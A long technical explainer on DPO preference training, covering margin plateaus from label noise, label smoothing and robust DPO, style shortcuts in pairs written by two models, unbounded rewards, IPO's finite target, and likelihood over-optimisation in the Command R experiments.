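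The team trained for one epoch, so repeated pairs can't explain the decline. The model was still learning from new pairs, and some of what it learned made it worse.

Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which this can happen. The model is a linear classifier, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and the ideal one. It is trained to prefer a stronger teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. On average, every step moves the model's arrow along the same line, given by the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. Part of that movement is towards the ideal arrow, and the rest reflects the teachers' errors.

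Suppose the student starts at 80% accuracy, the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, and all their errors are unrelated. The student's accuracy then rises to about 80.2%, falls back to 80% after roughly twice the best training length, and eventually approaches 57%. Unlimited new examples wouldn't prevent the decline. The distance travelled is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so halving either has the same effect. Real DPO also saturates, which this simplified loss leaves out.

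*Olmo 3* treated the learning rate and the dataset size as two controls on the total amount of optimisation. It swept both and chose the setting that did best on development benchmarks. The last column below shows the peak learning rate times the number of steps, relative to the first row.

| Model | Pairs | Peak learning rate | Steps of 128 pairs | Relative budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 150,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,172 | 1 |
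| 32B Think | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,563 | 1.2 |
| 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,031 | 22 |

All three runs used the same loss, β and learning-rate schedule shape. The Instruct run went far past 100,000 pairs, but its data also included judged pairs and multi-turn conversations. The best number of pairs for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the best number for another.

### Pairs that are already separated

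A margin can level off because the policy has already separated nearly every pair, which is the saturation described in the previous section. New pairs from the same source will not help, because the policy already separates most of them before training on them. The useful choices are to stop training or to find pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Mislabelled pairs stop the margin in a different way. Suppose that a share ε of the labels is flipped at random and that the model can't tell which ones. For pairs that otherwise look alike, it must settle on one margin m in the correct direction. The recorded label agrees with that direction in a share 1 − ε of cases, so the average loss is

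(1 − ε) × log(1 + e^(−m)) + ε × log(1 + e^m).

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. The best margin is therefore

m* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

A margin larger than m* would add more loss on the flipped pairs than it removed on the others. The logged average is lower than m* because each flipped pair contributes −m*. If the logged data has the same share of flips, ε, the average is (1 − 2ε) × m*.

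| Share of flipped labels, ε | Best margin, m* | Logged average margin | Lowest average loss | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 0.199 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.500 | 80% |

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. A held-out margin of 1.8 with 90% accuracy may therefore mean that the policy has learned all it can from the labels. A plateau at that margin is a success, and changing the learning rate should not move it.

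The loss can make this plateau look like the result of steps that are too small. At ε = 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.1 on each correctly labelled pair and 0.9 on each flipped one, for an average of 0.18. The gradients haven't vanished, but those from nine correctly labelled pairs cancel the one from a flipped pair. Lowering β leaves the ceiling on the logged margin unchanged and makes the policy move further to reach it. At ε = 0.1, m* corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01.

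The most direct check is to carefully relabel a few hundred held-out pairs. If the ceiling is the cause, accuracy on the corrected labels should be well above 1 − ε, and the average margin should be close to m*.

In real data, ε varies from pair to pair. Some pairs have a clear answer, while others are close to a tie, with ε near 0.5 and a best margin near 0. A dataset with many ties can therefore have a low average margin even if nobody made a mistake. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for training on noisy preferences, accounts for ties by estimating whether each label is correct, flipped or tied.

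### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a variant in 2023 called conservative DPO, which builds the ceiling into the loss. As *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) sets it out, the loss for each pair becomes

−(1 − ε) × log σ(m) − ε × log σ(−m),

where ε is now a setting that the user chooses. This is label smoothing, a standard technique in which a classifier trains towards, say, 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%. The formula is the same as the average loss above, but here it applies to every pair separately. Once a pair's margin exceeds m*, the gradient pushes it back down. At ε = 0.1 the training margin should therefore stop near 2.2 even if every label is correct, so anyone investigating a plateau should check this setting early.

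If the labels are noisy as well, smoothing lowers the ceiling a second time. With 10% of labels flipped and ε set to 0.1, the combined rate is 18% and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Robust DPO corrects for this by subtracting the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

[(1 − ε) × loss(m) − ε × loss(−m)]/(1 − 2ε),

where loss(m) is the standard DPO loss. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels, so the ceiling disappears. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that the correction assumes independent flips that are equally likely in both directions. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip breaks that assumption.

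Smoothing can also lower performance more than noisy labels do. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared methods on a planning dataset with deliberately flipped labels, using win rates against PaLM 2-L, a Google model. With 10% of labels flipped, standard DPO won 83.0% of comparisons and a version of conservative DPO won 73.4%. With 30% flipped, they won 79.6% and 70.6%. Tripling the noise therefore lowered standard DPO's win rate by less than 4 points, while switching to conservative DPO lowered it by 9 to 10 points. This version of conservative DPO gave each pair its own smoothing value, based on how strongly one answer was preferred, so a single constant ε might behave differently.

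### Pairs that give away who wrote the answer

The noise ceiling applies only if the model can't predict which labels are wrong. Size-labelled pairs may not meet that condition. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their best small-model pairs, its judgments matched the size label 80.5% of the time. If the disagreements were random flips, accuracy could not exceed about 80%. But the larger model wrote every chosen answer, so a policy that learns to favour the larger model's style can match the label on every pair, including those in which the smaller model gave the better answer.

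Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily this can happen. Consider a feature with no bearing on quality, such as bold text, and suppose that the two models write their answers independently. If the larger model uses bold in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, then a guess based only on bold text picks the chosen answer with probability

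½ + ½ × |p − q|.

With shares of 90% and 20%, that is 85%. More pairs from the same two models only repeat the lesson.

The researchers kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced its answers, which came from many models and which a judge had ranked. Qwen3-4B wrote the new chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the new rejected ones. The researchers trained six small chat models on each version for 1,000 steps. The original data raised every model's average score, by between 0.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The Qwen3 data improved three of the models, each by less than the original data had, and made the other three worse. Four other pairs of generators gave similarly weak results on average.

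Someone comparing only the reward curves would have chosen the single-pair dataset, which was the worse one. Averaged over models, generator pairs and learning rates, the single-pair runs had higher margins and about 27% higher reward accuracy.

Curci and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones by style alone. It used eleven formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text and bullet points, but not length. The classifier ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another. Length also helped distinguish the answers in the Qwen data, where the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset.

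This is good evidence that a shortcut was available but weaker evidence that it caused the poor scores, because the researchers didn't remove the style differences and retrain. They tested the idea indirectly by drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one model, from 0.82 to 2.00 for another and from 0.15 to 0.54 for a third, and fell slightly for a fourth. The judged data still produced larger gains for all four.

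The results are hard to reconcile with the success that Geng and colleagues had with two generators. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, which might explain the difference. But they also trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT checkpoint, and there training on the judged data gained 4.8 points while training on the single pairs lost 0.1 on average. The Olmo 3 team's precautions may matter. For Instruct, they mixed size-labelled pairs with judged ones, and in the chat and multi-turn data they dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Even so, Geng and Lambert (2026) report in their project slides, *Research in the Wild*, that one of the data problems they ran into was models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

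A held-out set written by the same two models won't expose the shortcut, because the same style cues still distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Testing for it requires pairs from other generators, or pairs in which a judge prefers the smaller model's answer. If the policy still favours the larger model's answer in the second kind of pair, it has probably learned to recognise which model wrote an answer.

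### What happens in a second epoch

All the limits so far assume that the model sees each pair once. When training repeats the data, the training margin often jumps at the start of each new epoch, so the curve looks like a staircase. The jump occurs because the model has already trained on the pairs in the new batch, even though the model itself has barely changed since the last batch of the previous epoch. The height of the jump shows how much more the first pass raised the margins of those pairs than the margins of pairs in general. The held-out curve has no such jump, and if it stays flat, the model is mostly memorising details in the second epoch.

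Memorisation also raises training accuracy above the noise ceiling. If 10% of labels are wrong and training accuracy reaches 99%, the policy must have fitted at least nine in ten of the wrong labels. The training margin is then rising because of memorisation. Conservative DPO limits this rise, because the margin of a memorised pair also stops at m*.

Practice on repeating epochs in DPO has changed. In 2023 the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, reported near-perfect training accuracy after one epoch of DPO. They took this as a sign of overfitting, but scores on the chat benchmarks of the time didn't suffer, and they trained their best model for three epochs. They found that longer DPO training did hurt when the preceding SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch. *Olmo 3*, like the earlier Tülu 3, used a single epoch.

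### A plateau at step 100

A user on a public forum reported that after they expanded a DPO dataset with broader and better data, the evaluation loss and rewards flattened at exactly step 100 in every run. Changing β and the learning rate made no difference.

A noise ceiling could explain why the plateau persists, but not why it always begins at the same step, because a higher learning rate should bring the policy to any limit in the data sooner. The fixed step suggests a cause tied to the step count. If the evaluation runs only every 100 steps, for example, the whole improvement could happen before the first point on the curve. The learning rate might also have decayed to almost zero by the time the plateau begins, whatever its peak. The user didn't give the learning rate schedule, batch size or evaluation interval, so the cause remains unknown. A short run that evaluates every ten steps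 and plots the learning rate would test both ideas.

### Stopping early, adding prompts and selecting pairs

Early stopping suits a run that has gone past its best point, provided that the decision to stop is based on task scores. In the experiments by Curci and colleagues, a higher margin went with worse data, so waiting for the margin to flatten could mean stopping too late. A later section describes a similar early peak in win rates from 2024. The method of stopping also matters, because interrupting a long run leaves the learning rate high. The *Olmo 3* team instead varied the dataset size and let the learning rate decay over each run. Either method involves a compromise, since a stop that suits chat may come too early for mathematics.

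The benefit of new prompts is hard to predict. The same team combined 50,000 pairs from their base mixture with 50,000 from a single subject, and found that extra coding prompts lowered coding scores. A prompt's subject doesn't guarantee that its two answers differ in a useful way. The team eventually tested nine candidate mixtures written by hand, and these beat random sampling.

The third option is to train on fewer, harder pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, score each pair with an existing DPO model and its reference model, then keep the 10% with the smallest margins. The scoring model can differ from the one being trained. Pairs with small margins have larger gradient weights, so the model should learn more from them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on four datasets and measured length-controlled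 win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 2.6% before DPO.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The random column may be the most useful for someone facing a plateau. Discarding nine tenths of the data at random lowered the average by only 0.2 points and improved the result on Skywork, so most of the pairs were adding little. Choosing the pairs by margin gave an average 1.1 points higher than choosing them at random.

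A weakness of the method is that it ranks pairs by signed margin, so pairs with strongly negative margins come first. Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable, and in a noisy dataset many of these pairs could be mislabelled. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that a high loss can mark either a mislabelled pair or a correct but difficult one. Reading a sample of the most negative pairs before training is an easy way to find out which kind is more common.

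Selecting data by removing easy pairs can also weaken a skill. When Qi and colleagues trained a separate reward model on their Skywork subset instead of the full dataset, its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 69% to 78%, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 84% to 61%.

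## Rewards with no finite target: a run that logged +15 and −35

Some reward curves don't flatten. In 2025 a newcomer to DPO described one in the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*. The chosen reward had risen to 15 and the rejected reward had fallen to −35, and the newcomer asked what these numbers meant. Someone correctly replied that they are scaled differences of log-probabilities, but didn't say whether such large values are a problem.

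The DPO loss alone can produce an ever-rising chosen reward. Von Csefalvay's post attributes this pattern to reward hacking, but a DPO run has no separate reward function to exploit.

The poster gave no β, model, dataset or loss. If β was 0.1, TRL's default, and the loss was standard DPO, the average chosen answer gained 150 nats of log-probability and the average rejected answer lost 350. The logged margin of 50 then corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 500 nats. The 350-nat drop is large but less extreme than it looks, because over a 300-token answer it makes each token about a third as likely as before, on average.

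Both assumptions could be wrong. The poster later asked about choosing SFT as the loss, and someone in a related thread, *DPOConfig - SFT as loss function*, warned that apo_zero, another of TRL's losses, often drives rejected rewards sharply negative. The value of β is easier to recover because TRL logs both rewards and log-probabilities. On a fixed set of held-out pairs, β equals the change in a reward divided by the change in the matching log-probability.

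### Which pairs still drive the run

At a margin of 50, the gradient weight σ(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the pair has effectively stopped contributing to training. If the curves were still moving, other pairs must have been causing the movement.

An average margin can hide such pairs, but the loss can reveal them. Suppose 99 of 100 pairs have a margin of 50 and one has a margin of 0. The mean margin is 49.5, but the single unresolved pair has a weight of 0.5, more than 10¹⁹ times the combined weight of the other 99. The mean loss is about 0.007, whereas it would be about 2 × 10⁻²² if every pair had a margin of 50.

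Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for how one pair affects another. For N pairs under plain gradient descent, the gap of pair j changes at the rate

(β/N) × Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) × (gⱼ · gᵢ),

where mᵢ is the margin of pair i and gᵢ is the gradient of its gap with respect to the weights. The dot product gⱼ · gᵢ is positive when a step that widens the gap of pair i also widens that of pair j. Once pair j has saturated, its own term in the sum is close to zero, but the terms from unsaturated pairs remain. If the chosen answers share a style, for example, an update that corrects one difficult pair can keep raising the margins of hundreds of easy ones.

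The dot product can also be negative, in which case the gap for a well-separated pair shrinks. Xu and colleagues tracked 50 pairs while training on about 11,600 mathematics problems with standard DPO. For four of the pairs, the gap rose above 100 nats and later fell back below it.

To find out what is driving a run like the one on the forum, one can read the training pairs with the lowest margins. These pairs may be difficult, close to a tie or mislabelled.

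### A ceiling on one side and no floor on the other

The two rewards have different limits. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the policy's log-probability for an answer cannot exceed 0. It follows that

chosen reward ≤ −β × log π_ref(chosen).

If the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −120 nats, the answer's reward at β = 0.1 can't exceed +12. Every chosen reward has such a limit, so a margin that keeps growing must eventually do so through the rejected reward. That reward can fall indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. In the forum run, the rejected reward already accounted for 35 of the 50-point margin.

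To reach the ceiling, the model would have to give the chosen answer, word for word, with probability 1. How close +15 is to the ceiling depends mainly on the answer's length. The table assumes a β of 0.1 and an average reference log-probability of −1 nat per token, or about 37% probability for a typical token.

| Answer length | Reference log-probability | Ceiling on the reward | Typical token probability at a reward of +15 |
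|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | −150 | +15 | 100% |
| 300 tokens | −300 | +30 | 61% |
| 1,000 tokens | −1,000 | +100 | 43% |

A reward of +15 thus means complete memorisation of a 150-token answer, but only a moderate change to a 1,000-token one. The remaining distance to the ceiling is −β times the current logged chosen log-probability, so a chosen log-probability approaching zero is a clearer sign of memorisation than any particular reward. With length-normalised DPO, the ceiling is β times the average number of nats per token, which is +5 at β = 5 in this example, regardless of length.

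A chosen reward of +15 is also unusual for being so far above zero. *From r to Q∗* (2024), a theoretical follow-up to the DPO paper, shows that both rewards fell on a summarisation task when SFT came before DPO, while the chosen reward stayed above zero without SFT. The log-ratio, averaged over answers sampled from the reference model, equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. If SFT has taught the reference model to write answers like the chosen ones, their average reward tends to fall. A large positive value suggests either that the chosen answers were unlike the reference model's own, perhaps because another model wrote them, or that the loss included an SFT term.

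### Why the loss has no finite minimum

The DPO loss for a pair, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin m rises but never reaches zero. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Unless something in the data counteracts this, a larger margin always lowers the loss slightly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that logistic loss has no minimum at any finite weights when the data is separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies it perfectly.

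*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows why DPO's KL constraint fails when people always prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer one answer to another with probability p, the answers' rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)). The difference is 1.4 when p is 80%, 4.6 when p is 99% and infinite when p is 100%. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β). An infinite difference therefore sends the rejected answer's probability to zero however large β is, because infinity divided by any finite β is still infinite.

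The KL penalty can't prevent this because a finite penalty can't outweigh an infinite reward. A policy that always gives one answer has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(answer) from the reference. In the example above, that is 120 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 12, which is also the ceiling on the chosen reward.

People rarely agree unanimously, but a dataset can easily make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the dataset records one person's choice, the recorded preference is 100% for one answer or the other. Even with three independent labels, all three favour the more popular answer 51% of the time. A model with enough capacity to fit every pair separately will learn each of those preferences as certain.

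*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model that has a separate parameter for every answer and is trained on pairs that share no answers. At the optimum every gap is infinite, for any β. According to the paper, β "can limit the speed at which the optimizer reaches the degenerate solution", but it can't change that solution. The optimum requires only that the rejected answers have zero probability and the chosen answers have some probability, however small. A later section describes runs in which the chosen answers became less likely.

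This also limits what the derivation of DPO guarantees. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. When each pair has one fixed label, the constraint has no effect even at that solution.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, whose separate reward model usually underfits such preferences. Regularisation during training keeps the reward model's outputs finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect.

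### IPO's finite target

Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). They first write a general objective that maximises some function of the preference probability, minus β times the KL divergence. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to the function log(p/(1 − p)), which is unbounded. IPO uses p itself, which can never exceed 1, so the KL term always matters. For a dataset of pairs, this leads to the loss

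IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²,

where Δ is the log-ratio gap. The factor of 2 arises because the derivation counts each pair in both orders. In the recorded order the target is 1/β, in the reverse order it is 0, and the best compromise is halfway between them. At β = 0.1 the target is therefore 5 nats. Below it, the gradient widens the gap, and above it, the gradient narrows the gap again. IPO would strongly pull back a pair at 500 nats, whereas DPO would leave it almost untouched.

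Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, the reference model gives each half the time, and A wins every comparison in the data. The optimal policy under DPO always gives A, while the optimal policy under IPO gives A with probability σ(1/(2β)).

Now suppose there are three equally likely answers and one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. IPO can't reach its target on all three pairs, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. The least-squares solution has a gap of 2/(3β) between A and C, and 1/(3β) for each of the other two pairs.

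| β | DPO's optimum, both cases | IPO's optimum, two answers | IPO's optimum, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always A | A 99.3%, B 0.7% | A 96.4%, B 3.4%, C 0.1% |
| 1 | Always A | A 62%, B 38% | A 45%, B 32%, C 23% |
| 10 | Always A | A 51%, B 49% | A 34%, B 33%, C 32% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran the three-answer case with a three-parameter policy, training for 18,000 steps and repeating each run ten times. DPO converged to always giving A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β grew. The results match the mathematics, but the experiment repeats the same three comparisons thousands of times, whereas a language model usually trains on each pair only a few times.

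IPO's target is easy to misread. If the loss uses summed log-probabilities, the margin βΔ at the target is 0.5 whatever β is, so a curve that settles near 0.5 is behaving as expected. But an older version of Hugging Face's TRL documentation states that its IPO loss averages log-probabilities over the answer's tokens. The target at β = 0.1 is then 5 nats per token, or 1,500 nats for two 300-token answers, which is three times the gap in the forum run. With averaging, a summed target of 5 nats would require β = 30. Someone who switches to IPO to restrain the rewards and leaves β at 0.1 may therefore restrain them very little. Some descriptions, including the survey by Raheja and Pochhi, also put the target at 1/β rather than 1/(2β).

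A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the policy's log-ratio towards the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/(2β). If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats and 1/(2β) is 5, a policy that reaches the target still favours the rejected answer by 15. Correcting that pair would require a β below 0.025, which would raise the target for every other pair by the same amount.

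### What slows the growth in practice

Several things usually stop a run long before the endpoint described by the infinite-margin argument. One is that the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Xu and colleagues show that, for a single pair under gradient descent, the margin eventually grows as log(β²t), where t is training time. Each additional unit of margin then takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Reaching a margin of 50 would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ times as long as reaching 5, so a pair can't get there in small steps on its own gradient.

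AdamW weakens this slowdown, as the HelpSteer3 section explained. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that for a linear classifier, Adam approaches its final direction in polynomial time. Gradient descent does so at a rate of only 1/log t, according to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). The small constant ε in Adam's denominator eventually restores the slowdown. Based on Kruzhilov's measurements, if every pair saturated together at β = 0.1, updates would fall to half size at a margin of about 13. This estimate is rough because gradients change during training, but it suggests that even AdamW needs some unsaturated pairs to raise the average margin to 50.

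Short training also limits the margin. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that ignores further gains once a pair's margin reaches a cap, set at 3.8 or lower. In moderate single-epoch training, the margins stayed below 3.8, so the method matched standard DPO. The cap took effect only over several epochs. The margin of 50 in the logged run is about 13 times 3.8.

Other setups easily reach a margin of 50. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW and β = 0.1 on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems. After 2,000 steps of four pairs, or about 16 passes through the data, the average gap was 1,540 nats, which would be logged as a margin of about 154. On the larger set of 11,600 problems, the gap reached 465 nats after about one pass, which is a logged margin of about 46, close to the forum run's. A margin of 50 therefore doesn't prove that a model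 has trained on the data many times.

The final gap also varied greatly between runs that differed only in random seed. After 1,000 steps, it was 785, 2,219, 152 and 348 nats for the four seeds, equivalent to logged margins from 15 to 222, so there is little point in choosing a particular reward as a danger threshold.

As the section on Olmo 3 explained, noisy labels give the loss a finite optimum. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, flipping 5% of the labels cut the gap from 1,041 to 114 nats. Under IPO with a target of 5, the gap stayed between 0.5 and 7.2 nats in all seven models they tested. But controlling the gap did not by itself improve the answers. In a separate comparison on IFEval, IPO scored 1 to 2 points below DPO for all three models.

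### When a higher β helps

With a higher β, each pair saturates at a smaller gap. The gradient weight falls to 1% at a gap of 46 nats when β is 0.1, but at 9 nats when β is 0.5. In a run of fixed length with clean, fairly similar pairs, this can keep the policy much closer to the reference. Raising β makes sense when the model has drifted too far in one or two epochs, provided that β is already above the range where it mainly controls step size.

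The reward plot is a poor way to judge the result, because a higher β can raise the curves even when the policy has moved less, as in the HelpSteer3 sweep. The log-probabilities, or a separate measurement of KL divergence, show whether the change worked.

Raising β has less effect when a few unresolved pairs are driving the changes in the rest. A pair that the policy ranks strongly in the wrong order already has a weight close to 1, and multiplying its negative margin by a larger β moves the weight even closer to 1. Correcting or removing the bad pairs addresses the cause.

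When the reference model prefers the rejected answer, a higher β can also practically stop training on that pair before the policy ranks it correctly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's gradient can fade while the policy still prefers the rejected answer, because the gradient's weight on each pair depends only on improvement over the reference. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 20 nats and training has closed 15 of them, the weight is 0.18 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0006 at β = 0.5.

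If training continues for many epochs on fixed labels, a higher β only postpones the drift. A finite optimum requires a different loss, such as IPO or the label smoothing described in the previous section. Fisch and colleagues train a separate reward model and use a squared loss to match each pair's margin to the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Each pair then has its own finite target, which can be small for near-ties and large for clear preferences.

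Fisch and colleagues also propose adding an actual KL penalty to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The two models appear here in the opposite order from RLHF's penalty. This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for answers that the reference model gives approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs the tiny gains from a wider margin. With two equally likely answers and β = 0.1, the optimal gap is about 29 nats at γ = 0.01 and 53 nats at γ = 0.001. With real text, the penalty protects what the reference model normally produces, and hardly protects the rejected answer in the dataset directly, because the reference model would almost never write that particular answer.

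Stopping early doesn't require a new loss function, but one stopping point can't suit every pair. In a simplified model that treats an answer as a bag of words, Fisch and colleagues show that the chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough to protect pairs with similar answers may leave the model undertrained on pairs with very different answers.

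For the forum run, the first thing to try is probably stopping earlier. At a margin of 50, the model can't have been learning anything more from most of its pairs, so the poster could generate answers from each saved checkpoint and keep the one with the best answers. If only the last checkpoint survives, a shorter run that saves more often would take less compute than a search over β.

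## Larger rewards without better answers: the Command R experiments

The forum poster's curves could not show whether the model's answers were still improving. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (October 2024), Shi, Land and colleagues tracked answer quality alongside the likelihoods that DPO changes. Answers were usually best when the chosen answer had a moderate likelihood, and quality often fell in the runs with the largest gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers.

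The team trained the 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Command R, Cohere's chat model. They used 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and an internal set of more than 100,000 pairs covering conversation, code, safety and other tasks. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once the chosen answer leads by a fixed amount. They tried six values of each method's regularisation coefficient (β in DPO). Training lasted one epoch, which was about 1,960 steps on UltraFeedback.

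### What the team measured

Shi and colleagues calculated the average log-likelihood per token of the chosen and rejected answers in held-out pairs, without subtracting the reference model's values. Since the reference model is frozen, subtracting its values would only shift each answer's curve, and multiplying by β would only rescale it. A rising chosen log-likelihood therefore means a rising chosen reward, except that the usual reward is summed over tokens, which gives long answers more weight. For a 300-token answer at β = 0.1, an increase from −1.2 to −1.0 nats per token raises the reward by 6.

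To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 prompts and scored the answers with a separate reward model. They compared each score with that of a competitor's answer, mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo:

win probability = σ(score of the model's answer − score of the competitor's answer).

Unlike a win rate, this average depends on the size of each win. A lead of 0.1 on every prompt would give a 100% win rate but a win probability of only 52.5%. The reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of such models. But the study had no human raters, so any bias in the reward model affects all of the study's quality results.

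### The best answers were in the middle

When Shi and colleagues plotted win probability against chosen log-likelihood, a quadratic fitted the points better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the 7B model and 26% for the 35B model. This is decent evidence that the relationship is curved, though many points are checkpoints from the same runs and so aren't independent. Results against four other competitors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, were similar.

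The team also mapped win probability against both likelihoods at once. The best checkpoint was often in the middle of the range, whereas it would have combined a high chosen likelihood with a low rejected one if a larger separation always helped. In the UltraFeedback runs with DPO and IPO, very large differences between the two likelihoods coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch.

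The settings with the largest differences typically had the lowest chosen likelihoods. So in these runs the answers got worse while the chosen reward was falling, and someone watching only for a runaway chosen reward would have missed the problem.

Models with a higher chosen likelihood scored better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but their wording varied less across answers. Part of the factual advantage may have come from the scoring, which favors brevity because it counts the words an answer shares with a short reference answer. When asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%, while another gave a correct two-sentence answer and scored 8.7%. The team found the same trend when they rescored Natural Questions using GPT-4o to judge correctness, so brevity did not explain all of the advantage.

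Answer length doesn't explain the main result either, because length had no significant correlation with chosen likelihood. Adding a likelihood term on chosen answers, which a later section covers, had little effect on quality unless it changed the likelihood.

### Two warning signs in the next-token probabilities

If a moderate fall in chosen likelihood can help and a large one can hurt, the likelihood curve alone doesn't show when to stop training. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most probable next tokens.

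They measure the entropy of those ten probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are similar and low when one token has most of the probability. The example below uses three tokens instead of ten and assumes all other tokens have negligible probability.

| Stage | Chosen answer's token | Alternative A | Alternative B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.88 bits |
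| Middle | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.56 bits |
| Late | 2% | 90% | 8% | 0.54 bits |

The chosen token's log-probability falls from −0.22 to −0.92 to −3.91. Entropy rises at first because the alternatives become closer in probability to the chosen token, which can make answers more varied. It then falls because alternative A now has most of the probability, though the preference data gives no evidence that A is a good continuation. In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as win probability.

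The other warning sign is a fall in the combined probability of the top tokens. Here, the entropy is calculated after rescaling the top three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Stage | Top three tokens | Combined probability | Entropy of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 20%, 5% | 95% | 1.02 bits |
| After | 25%, 20%, 15% | 60% | 1.55 bits |

Entropy alone would seem fine here, but the chance of sampling a token outside the top three has risen from 5% to 40%. Many of those tokens fit the context badly, and sampling them can make the model switch languages partway through an answer (code-switching).

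Text-generation software often excludes unlikely tokens, which hides some of this damage. Shi and colleagues sampled only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. Before the change, that set contains two tokens. Afterwards, the top three tokens add up to less than 75%, so the set also includes less likely ones.

The evidence for falling entropy is broader than the evidence for falling combined probability. With the 35B model on the internal data, entropy and win probability dropped together after 500 steps in the most extreme DPO and IPO settings. In a 7B run on the same data, both later recovered. The combined probability fell clearly only in the hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback.

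The team proposes stopping a run when entropy falls below a threshold, but doesn't give a threshold or test the rule. A fixed threshold would be hard to set, because a model should be nearly certain of the next token in some tasks and uncertain in others, such as picking a random number. A reversal in a run's entropy trend is more informative than any particular entropy value.

### The same peak in a later study

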